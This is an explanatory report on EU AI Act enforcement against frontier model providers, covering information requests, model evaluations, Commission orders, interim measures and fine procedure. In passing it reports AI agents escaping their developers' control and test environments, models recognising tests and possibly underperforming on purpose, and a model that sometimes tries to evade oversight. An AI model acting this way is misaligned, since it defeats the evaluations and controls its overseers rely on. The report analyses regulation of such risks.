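Later press reports identify only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests under the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links their letters to the summer's incidents. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), however, Virkkunen says the Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring, nearly the same list as in August. The two companies may well have been among the August recipients, but these reports do not confirm it.

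According to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission said it was not naming the recipients because these were simple requests. If so, it has changed its practice. In January 2024 it named the services it had questioned under the Digital Services Act, including AliExpress and Zalando, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). It had also announced a request to Meta about Instagram and its deadline, 22 December 2023, according to EU Reporter. That was apparently a simple request too, since the announcement said the Commission could follow it with a request by decision if Meta did not reply.

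### Is there such a thing as a simple request?

In competition law, Article 18 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) allows the Commission to ask for information "by simple request or by decision". A company may choose not to answer a simple request, but if it does answer, it must not give false or misleading information. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a decision, which has to mention the company's right to have the EU courts review it. The company can then be fined for an incomplete or missing answer, and can also face periodic penalty payments that grow with each day of delay.

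In an antitrust investigation of the artificial-turf industry, the Commission raided several companies in June 2023 and then sent a simple request to Eurofield, a company in the industry (HSF Kramer, 2025). It eventually fined Eurofield for an incomplete reply, under the provision that applies to requests by decision. This was the first such fine in any antitrust investigation. The law firm A&L Goodbody advises executives to take even simple requests seriously and to ask the Commission about any ambiguous question.

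The Digital Services Act has the same two kinds of request, simple requests and requests by decision. Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows periodic penalty payments only for requests by decision. One difference is that an incomplete answer to even a simple request can lead to a fine.

Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information". On this wording, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring its first request and need not send a second.

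| Response to a first, simple request | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading answer | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Incomplete answer | No fine without a decision | Fine | Fine |
| No answer | No fine without a decision | No fine without a decision | Fine |
| Penalty that grows daily | Only after a decision | Only after a decision | No clear power |

Commentators disagree about what happens when a provider does not answer a request. Euractiv writes that the Commission can send a new request, after which the company risks a fine. This procedure matches the one under the Digital Services Act but is not in the text of the AI Act. A commentator quoted by The Next Web says instead that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

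The second reading fits the text better, but a provider fined for not answering a single letter would have some arguments. The Commission chose a title that, in two neighbouring fields of law, means a company need not reply. Article 91 also requires the letter to mention the fines for bad answers, but doesn't require it to mention the fine for not answering. If the letter left that fine out, the provider could argue that it had misunderstood its position in good faith, and the Commission would have to show at least negligence. The Commission would therefore be wise to send a clear second request before imposing a fine, and it probably will.

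The title could also matter for a provider's rights. In competition cases, the EU courts have not applied the *Orkem* protection to simple requests, because companies do not have to answer them. Providers must answer requests under the AI Act, so the protection should apply whatever the Commission calls the letter. For the same reason, a provider might be able to challenge a request in court straight away, since the Commission would find it hard to argue that a letter is too informal for a court to review but binding enough to justify a fine.

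If a company still doesn't respond, the Commission has less leverage than it has over online platforms. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on setting the amount, and the proceedings regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but neither clearly gives the Commission the power to impose them. The Commission can threaten a large single fine, but it has no clear power to add to the penalty for each further week of silence. A provider that expects a fine anyway would therefore have less reason to hand over a damaging document quickly.

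### What is known of the replies

By early December 2026 neither the Commission nor any recipient had published a reply to the August letters. The Commission had also not published the deadlines, said how many companies met them, or announced formal proceedings based on either strand. The Office may have acted since then, because it can ask follow-up questions, return to informal talks or drop a matter without telling the public.

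Outsiders had the same difficulty with the Digital Services Act. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the Commission's case against the social network X, calls enforcement "substantially opaque" because so few legal documents are public. Under that law, however, people usually knew which company the Commission had questioned.

The public will find it easier to follow the results of the copyright requests than those of the security requests. Developers must publish summaries of their training data, so anyone can check whether a developer that had no summary has since posted one. A laboratory that improves the protection of its model weights after a letter from the Commission has good reasons not to describe the change publicly.

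## Evaluating a model

The AI Office has to test a model to check what it does, because a provider's answers to a request for information show only how the company describes it. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the office that power and obliges the provider to supply the necessary access. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under this article. EU officials had two of the most capable models tested that year, but only because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed.

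### Two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered through formal requests is "insufficient";
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

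The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but it must first ask for information. The letters of August 2026 could therefore lead to evaluations. If a company's reply leaves the Office unable to judge its safeguards, the Office can argue that it needs to test them. The company might respond that another question would have been enough, and the Act doesn't specify how many rounds of questions are required. The Office can evaluate systemic risk without an earlier request, so it can move faster with the most capable models.

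In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, which would help it decide what access to request.

The Commission then requests access. It must give its reasons as well as the details required in a request for information. Under the proceedings regulation, the Commission makes this request by formal decision. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A provider can challenge such a decision in the EU courts, so the Commission has to justify its demands more carefully than in a "simple request".

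### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and the others work in research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector, according to the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At least 80% of the experts must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one country.

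The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as one with systemic risk. As the European Commission's *Article 90* page sets out, the alert must give reasons and contain:

- a contact point for the model's provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for raising the alert;
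- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but sending it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. According to Springlex (2025), an online copy of the panel's rules, this threshold reflects how much an alert can affect a provider. Only one third of the members need to agree for the panel to ask the Commission to issue a request for information (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

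An alert does not force the Commission to act. After informing the Board, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter, and it can investigate a systemic risk without an alert. The main effect of an alert is probably political, because a majority of the experts the Commission chose would have described a specific danger in writing. If the Commission did nothing, it would find that hard to explain later.

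The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, because alerts go through a secure channel and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them. The panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, and afterwards contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

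### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (the connections through which software sends requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The proceedings regulation is much more specific, and in it the European Commission lists the forms of access below. The right-hand column gives examples of typical uses, which the regulation does not spell out.

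| Form of access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Give the model thousands of tasks automatically and count how often it succeeds |
| Internal access | Test versions that only staff can use, such as one without the public product's filters |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model works, including its safeguards |
| Model weights | Retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that its normal training suppresses |
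| Hosting infrastructure | Examine how the company runs the model and protects it from theft |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Observe the model's internal workings during an exchange and alter them partway through |

Under the regulation, access may include, but is "not limited to", everything that the provider's own employees have. However, it must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission could hardly demand the weights to check whether a company has a copyright policy. It would have a much better case if it suspected that the model could help someone build a biological weapon and that the public filters were hiding this.

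The law firm CMS pointed out the breadth of these powers in March 2026, when the Commission published a draft. The final version still lists the weights and the hosting infrastructure, although Article 92 mentions neither. A provider might argue in court that the Commission has given itself more power than the Act allows. The Commission would reply that these are "further appropriate technical means". It would probably win on most of the list, because the Act expressly includes source code, which companies also guard closely.

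The regulation doesn't say whether evaluators would receive a copy of the model's weights or use the weights on the provider's computers. Anyone who holds a copy has to protect it against theft, so the Commission has a strong reason to choose the provider's computers, even if it then depends on the provider for technical help.

The Commission can also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). These standards matter because a provider could grant access but still make a serious evaluation impossible. Testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can take thousands of attempts. Evaluators with a slow connection or a low daily limit might finish only a fraction of them before the deadline. The provider must also remove any other constraint that would "materially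 impede" the evaluation.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the test questions might work out what the Commission suspected, or train its next model to pass. But logs also help a provider notice a stolen account, and they would help both sides resolve any later disagreement about what the model had done. The Commission may therefore require this only as far as is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without the provider's logs, the evaluators need to keep very good records of their own.

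### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it will often need to because its safety unit has only about 40 people. It can publish a call for applications and may keep a standing list of suitable candidates. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service under the EU's general rules on public contracts. Direct appointment from the panel looks the fastest, but most panel members have other jobs, and a large evaluation also needs engineers and computing power.

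Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one under evaluation. The Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, the Commission must "take into account" these links, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. Experts must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

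Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the person or organisation has adequate security procedures. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and are bound by the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy.

The provider can submit reasoned objections if it believes that an expert lacks the required skills or independence. It cannot veto the appointment, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks the required skills or independence. The clause on ending appointments refers to the wrong paragraph for these objections, but a court would probably overlook the error. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or who fails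 to protect confidential information.

These rules are difficult to apply in such a small field. People learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by working with the companies that build them, which normally require a contract before giving outsiders deeper access. The regulation refers to contractual relationships in general, not only paid ones. An evaluator who worked for free but signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI could have a link that the Commission must consider. An academic with no such links would easily satisfy the rules, but might never have tested a model without the safeguards used in its public version.

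The AI Office faces a similar problem with the external evaluators that providers use to meet their own duties under Article 55. In July 2026 it presented a proposal for scoring these evaluators on qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations attended, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office had selected the participants, so this number is only a rough indication of the field's size.

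The Office is considering embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a provider's models, systems and staff for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. It plans a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators among the topics, both common ways to stop people from growing too close to a company they assess. Embedding would give more people the necessary experience, but it would also create more of the contracts that count against an expert under Article 92. The Commission will have to decide how much a past contract matters when the expert's job was to scrutinise the company, because excluding everyone with such a contract would leave very few people who could do the work.

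### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and said it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the British AI Security Institute could test the model, but no EU body could. Anthropic and the Commission met four or five times without much progress.

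In May the dispute became public. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the hearing that the Office had talked with Anthropic but still had no access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed.

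By contrast, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission that month to offer access to a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, notes that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives while access to Anthropic's model remained uncertain. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

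Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco at the end of May to make their case to Anthropic in person. Within days, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected testers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on terms for secure access. In June, a US export order shut down some versions of the model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview access.

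On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had been using that version for three months. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither side had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not have the newer version 5.1.

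### Voluntary and compelled access

*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Nothing public suggests that the Commission adopted a decision under Article 92, although The Next Web treats the access as one of the first examples of the AI Act working as intended. ENISA is also a separate agency with no power to enforce the Act. It mainly needs these models to help defend European networks, whereas the AI Office would test them to find out whether a provider assesses and limits systemic risks properly.

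Under Article 92, the Commission decides who may test a model, which version they get and when, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It can insist on a version without filters and on enough capacity to run its tests. When access is voluntary, the company largely makes these decisions, and the Commission cannot count on getting an unfiltered version or enough capacity.

It is less clear that the Commission could have compelled access to Mythos. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. In late May, Anthropic was still supplying Mythos mainly to about 40 American companies, some government bodies and British financial institutions, according to The Next Web. The company could have argued that it had not placed the model on the EU market, and that selling its other models there made no difference. That argument would have been much weaker once a European customer could use Mythos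 commercially. The EU may still have to negotiate for access to models that a developer shares only with a few partners abroad.

The American export order shows another difficulty. If the US government prohibits a company from sharing a model abroad and the Commission orders it to provide access, the company has to disobey one of them. The Commission could try to avoid this by sending its evaluators to the company's premises, but export rules can also cover access by foreign nationals.

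### What a test can establish

An evaluation is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If the model breaks into a well-defended test network, it clearly has that ability, whatever its provider wrote in the model report. When a model fails, even evaluators who tried hard can only show that a dangerous ability is unlikely.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Because this duty concerns the company's conduct, a model's dangerous behaviour in a test is not automatically a breach of the Act. The Commission would normally also need documents to prove, for example, that the company had missed an obvious danger or had known about it and added no adequate safeguard. The test result may also apply only to the version tested, and developers update their models often.

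It is even harder to predict how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. In 2026 the most capable models often suspected they were being tested, and some said so in their written reasoning. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with real users, so a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. This mostly affects tests of whether a model deceives people or resists control, but it can also affect tests of ability if the model deliberately performs badly. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, and at its October meeting the scientific panel discussed how well people can still monitor such models.

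Evaluators with deeper access to a model may find signs in its internal state that it has recognised a test. They can also change that state and check whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are still imperfect. Records of ordinary use can also help, because they show how the model behaved in conditions that looked less like a test. The AI Office's questions for the January workshop mention incident records and logs of how companies use models internally. Such records would be especially useful for evaluating AI agents, whose most serious failures may occur only in long tasks that evaluators did not think to try.

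## Orders, commitments and withdrawal from the market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider what to do if the AI Office finds that the provider is breaching its duties or that its model is dangerous. The measures range from publishing a missing document to taking the model off the EU market.

### Three measures and their conditions

The Commission may use Article 93 only "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists a further condition for only one of the three measures.

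| What the Commission can require | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Although Article 93 describes these measures as requests, the European Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with one. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the Act itself.

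Compliance measures suit simple failures. The Commission could tell a company to publish its training summary by a certain date, or tell a foreign company to appoint a representative. But these measures cover only Articles 53 and 54. The Commission cannot use them to make a company protect its model weights better, because the extra duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55. It can fine the company for the breach, but to prescribe a remedy it must either evaluate the model first or restrict the model's availability.

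Mitigation measures therefore depend on the AI Office using its formal evaluation power. ENISA's voluntary tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would probably not be enough, whatever their results. The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern", but documented tests in which a model gave real help with making a pathogen would probably qualify. The Commission could then require stricter filters.

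The most drastic measure has no further condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could withdraw a model without evaluating it or finding an infringement. In practice it has less freedom. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the Act's obligations, so a provider could argue that the Commission must first identify a breach. EU law also requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works, so a court would probably not accept withdrawal over a missing copyright policy if the Commission had never told the company to write one.

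The provider also has a right to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. Under the market surveillance rules that Article 94 applies, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

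The Act sets no timetable or format for the structured dialogue that the AI Office may open before the Commission requests a measure.

If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate such a risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". For example, if the Office finds that a company's AI agents can escape from their test environment, the company could offer to disconnect that environment from the internet and have an outside evaluator check the separation every quarter. If the Commission accepts, the matter ends without a finding that the company broke the law.

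Christoph compares these commitments with those in EU competition law, where companies can also end an investigation by offering remedies. Both sides save time, the company avoids a ruling that others could use against it, and the Commission gets safeguards designed by people who know the model well. But other providers learn little about what the law requires, especially since Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to publish the commitments.

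The mechanism covers only systemic risks. A provider can still offer informal promises about copyright or documentation, but cannot use the mechanism to settle a dispute about them. For the AI systems that the Office supervises, however, the omnibus text on EUR-Lex lets the Office accept commitments on any relevant provision of the Act.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a company just for breaking a binding commitment about a model. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is offered by the company. The omnibus expressly allows penalties for broken commitments about AI systems, as the Digital Services Act does for platforms. For models, the Commission might argue that its decision to make the commitment binding turned it into a requested measure. If the original problem was a breach of the Act, it would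 be safer to fine the company for that breach.

### Reopening a closed case

If the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine and finds no grounds for one, it must close them by decision. When a downstream provider's complaint prompted the case, that company may comment before the Commission closes it. Under Article 6 of the proceedings regulation, the European Commission can later reopen the case, including when:

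- the measures it requested are ineffective;
- the provider has not respected its binding commitments;
- the closing decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks that the model poses at EU level have changed significantly.

The word "including" allows the Commission to reopen cases for other reasons too. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the draft regulation would create "a permanent state of legal uncertainty". It wanted the Commission to reopen cases only on significant new evidence. The omnibus limits the grounds for reopening to three for AI systems, but the Commission kept the rule for models open-ended.

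A change in systemic risk may well become the most common reason for the Commission to reopen a case, because developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools. For example, a company might promise to block requests about known methods of attack, and an update might then enable the model to find new ones. The Commission could then reopen the case even though the company had kept its promise.

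Article 6 does not fit cases where a company offers commitments before the Commission has opened any proceedings, because there are none to reopen. The Commission would presumably open proceedings for the first time, and the company would reply that the Commission had already declared the matter closed.

### Interim measures

A full investigation can take months or years. Article 5(3) of the proceedings regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, under three conditions:

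- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- the evidence shows an infringement at first sight, which lawyers call a prima facie finding;
- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings.

The AI Act sets no time limit for such an order, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

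Under the AI Act, the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens a case, which is unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, it orders them during proceedings, and it has recently done the same in competition law. According to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU*, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025, took a further formal step in February 2026, and then ordered the company to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while the investigation continued.

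In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) called this limit arbitrary and warned that it could leave the public exposed during a long investigation. The Commission kept the limit. It can still use Article 93 after opening proceedings, so the gap in protection is smaller than it appears.

Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The final text contains no express confirmation, but the definitions suggest that they can. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, "making available" covers any commercial supply of a model, not only the first. An order against making a model available can therefore stop further supply of a model already on the market.

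The Commission would have more difficulty stopping a model that has not yet been released in the EU. A company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so before release there may be no infringement on which to base an order. However, the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can begin before release, and the Commission could more easily stop a company that had ignored that duty.

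### Is there a legal basis for them?

The Digital Services Act itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures against platforms. The AI Act contains no such provision for models, and the Commission added the power in an implementing regulation, a type of law it adopts to work out the details of an act passed by Parliament and the Council.

CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that the power went beyond the AI Act and that the Commission should delete it. It also objected that companies would have no right to be heard, and said the Commission should at least need evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk supported the power, citing the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before they have full proof of a danger. He also pointed out that failures in one model can quickly affect many companies and users. Each side had an interest in the outcome, since CCIA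 Europe represents the industry and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

The legal case against the power to take a model off the market is fairly strong. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its basis. One concerns evaluations, and the other, Article 101(6), requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Taking a model off the market is hard to fit under either provision. In a 2014 case about a European network of employment services, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to the parent law but may not amend or supplement it.

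The Commission could also rely on *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court held that it could order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements would be ineffective if a company could do irreparable damage before the final decision. The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93, which already allows it to withdraw a model. CCIA Europe overlooks that provision when it claims that the Act grants such powers only for AI systems.

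The Court limited this implied power in 1984, when it annulled an interim order against Ford because the order went beyond what the final decision could have required. Proceedings under Article 101 can end in a fine but not a ban, so the Commission would have to link an interim ban to Article 93, although Article 5(3) links it to proceedings for a fine.

In an emergency, the Commission would probably do better to use Article 93 directly, because the borrowed rules already let it act without hearing the company first. It can also clearly fine a company that disobeys under Article 93, whereas Article 101 does not mention disobeying an interim measure. The main advantage of Article 5(3) is that it requires only a prima facie finding, which could matter if the Commission has worrying evidence but no time to complete an evaluation. No court has yet ruled on the provision.

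### What withdrawal would mean in practice

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that users already have. The Act does not define restriction, but it could mean limiting a model to vetted customers or switching off some of its functions in the EU. Applying these terms to models takes some interpretation, and the effect of each measure depends on how the company distributes the model.

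**A model that the provider runs on its own servers** is the easiest to remove. Customers send requests over the internet and never hold a copy, so the provider can withdraw and recall the model at once by refusing those requests. In response to the US export order of June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would abruptly disable its most advanced models, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul la modelele* (2026). The Commission began assessing the practical consequences and said that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

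An EU order would cover only the EU market. To block European customers, the provider would have to identify them by billing address or internet connection, and some would get around the block. It would also have to arrange the same block with cloud companies that offer the model. The order would not stop the provider's own staff from using the model in a laboratory abroad. Withdrawal would therefore have done little to prevent agents from breaking out of internal tests, and mitigation measures would be more useful against that danger.

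**A model built into other companies' products** is just as easy to switch off, but doing so affects many more people. A translation service or a medical assistant might stop working even though its maker had done nothing wrong. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German software teams, recommends designing products so that a setting changes the model, and trying out a second supplier in advance. Changing the setting is quick, but the new model may behave differently, so the company has to test the product again.

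Article 93 gives the provider's customers no right to comment before the Commission issues an order. The Commission should still consider them when it decides whether a measure is "appropriate", and it could allow a transition period if the danger permits. Some customers run a licensed copy of the model on their own machines. The provider could ask them to delete it, but might have no technical way to disable it.

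**Once a model's weights are public**, a provider can do little to recall it. The provider can remove the files from its own page and stop offering the model through its own service, but it cannot reach copies that others have downloaded. In its objection to the Commission's draft rules on access, the software industry association BSA (2026) pointed out that a single open model may be running in thousands of places across the EU and that its developer may no longer host it. CCIA Europe called interim measures potentially "technically unworkable" for such models.

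An order could still slow the spread of new copies and discourage companies from building on the model. But Article 93 applies only to the provider, so the Commission could not use it against others who host the files. National authorities could act against unsafe products built on the model, but only one product at a time. The Commission has by far the most influence over an open-weight model before its release, although its legal position is also weakest then.

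### The warning of 11 September

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier cited these powers on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents. He said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand risk mitigation and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" the models. Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) reported this as a threat of bans.

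Regnier described the Commission's powers but did not announce that it would use them. He said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Later that month, the Commission was assessing the laboratories' recent safety improvements, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

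By early December the Commission had not announced any orders under Article 93, interim measures or binding commitments. It could have requested a minor measure without telling the public, since Article 93 does not require publication. A withdrawal would be much harder to conceal, because European customers would notice when they lost access to the model.

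## From opening a case to a fine and its review in court

The AI Act contains few rules on how the European Commission gets from a suspected breach to a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it "an opportunity to be heard" before imposing a fine. Most of the other rules are in the proceedings regulation.

In an imaginary case, an American developer called Larkfield sells companies in the EU access to a model with systemic risk but has no office there. A Dutch company that builds translation software on the model complains that Larkfield's documentation omits serious failures. After seeing Larkfield's test results, the AI Office suspects that Larkfield knew of the failures and left them out of its assessment of systemic risks, which would be a second breach.

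| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Office investigates | None for the Office; the Commission sets a deadline for each answer it demands |
| The Commission opens proceedings | None |
| The Commission sends preliminary findings | None |
| Larkfield's outside advisers ask for wider access to the evidence | One week after they get access |
| Larkfield replies in writing | Set by the Commission, at least 21 days |
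| The Commission fines Larkfield or closes the case | None, apart from the limitation period |
| Larkfield sues in the General Court | Two months and ten days after notification of the fine |
| The Commission collects the fine | Five years after the decision becomes final, with restarts |

The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. Larkfield could rely only on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles everyone to have the EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time. In competition cases, the EU courts have normally annulled a decision for delay only if the delay made it harder for the company to defend itself.

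### Opening the case

The European Commission may have done most of its investigating before it opens proceedings. The proceedings regulation lets it use its other powers first, so it may already have demanded documents, tested the model and requested changes.

Opening the case restarts the period within which the Commission can fine Larkfield, ends the Commission's power to order interim measures under the regulation, and triggers the regulation's confidentiality rules.

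The regulation doesn't say how strong the Commission's suspicion must be before it opens a case, and it doesn't require the Commission to announce the opening publicly. It also doesn't require any interval between the opening and the preliminary findings, so both could come on the same day, once the Commission's provisional case was complete.

### The findings and the reply

The preliminary findings set out the allegations Larkfield has to answer. Since a fine requires intent or negligence, the Commission needs to explain why it thinks Larkfield knew, or should have known, that its risk assessment was incomplete. In competition cases, the EU courts do not let the Commission fine a company for an infringement the company had no chance to comment on. The same rule very likely applies here, so if the Office discovers a third breach, the Commission will have to send further findings.

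Larkfield has at least 21 calendar days to reply, starting on the working day after it receives the findings. It can ask for more time, as it can with a request for information. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or somewhat less than 40,000 words in total. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Larkfield can attach its test logs but cannot move its legal arguments into an annex. The reply must be in an official EU language, and a Chinese developer would have to translate its supporting documents too.

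Filing at the last minute is risky because the Commission may ignore anything it receives after the deadline, and it treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. If Larkfield files on the last evening and the Commission acknowledges the reply the next morning, the reply is late on a strict reading. The Commission must acknowledge receipt "without delay", and a court would probably not let it benefit from its own slowness, but a careful lawyer would still file a day early.

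Larkfield has no right to an oral hearing. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that competition cases offer both an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, who settles procedural disputes. It argued that written submissions may not be enough in disputes over a model's architecture or training. The Commission added neither to the final text. Leaving out the oral hearing is probably lawful, since the EU courts generally accept that a company can exercise its right to be heard in writing. The lack of a hearing officer may matter more, because the Commission decides any dispute over deadlines or access to documents until the case reaches a court.

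### Who may read the evidence

Larkfield can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings, and only if it asks. Suppose the Commission argues that other developers assess such risks much more thoroughly, and relies on internal test reports from two of Larkfield's rivals. The reports contain business secrets, but Larkfield can hardly respond to the comparison without seeing them.

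The regulation therefore gives Larkfield less access than its outside advisers. Larkfield receives the documents that the Commission mentions in its findings, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file without redactions. Larkfield must give the Commission their names in advance, and none may be Larkfield employees, which excludes its in-house lawyers and engineers.

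These advisers must accept the Commission's terms of disclosure. They must not tell Larkfield what the confidential documents contain, and they may have to read some of them on the Commission's premises. Advisers who go to work for Larkfield or a competitor during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must inform the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

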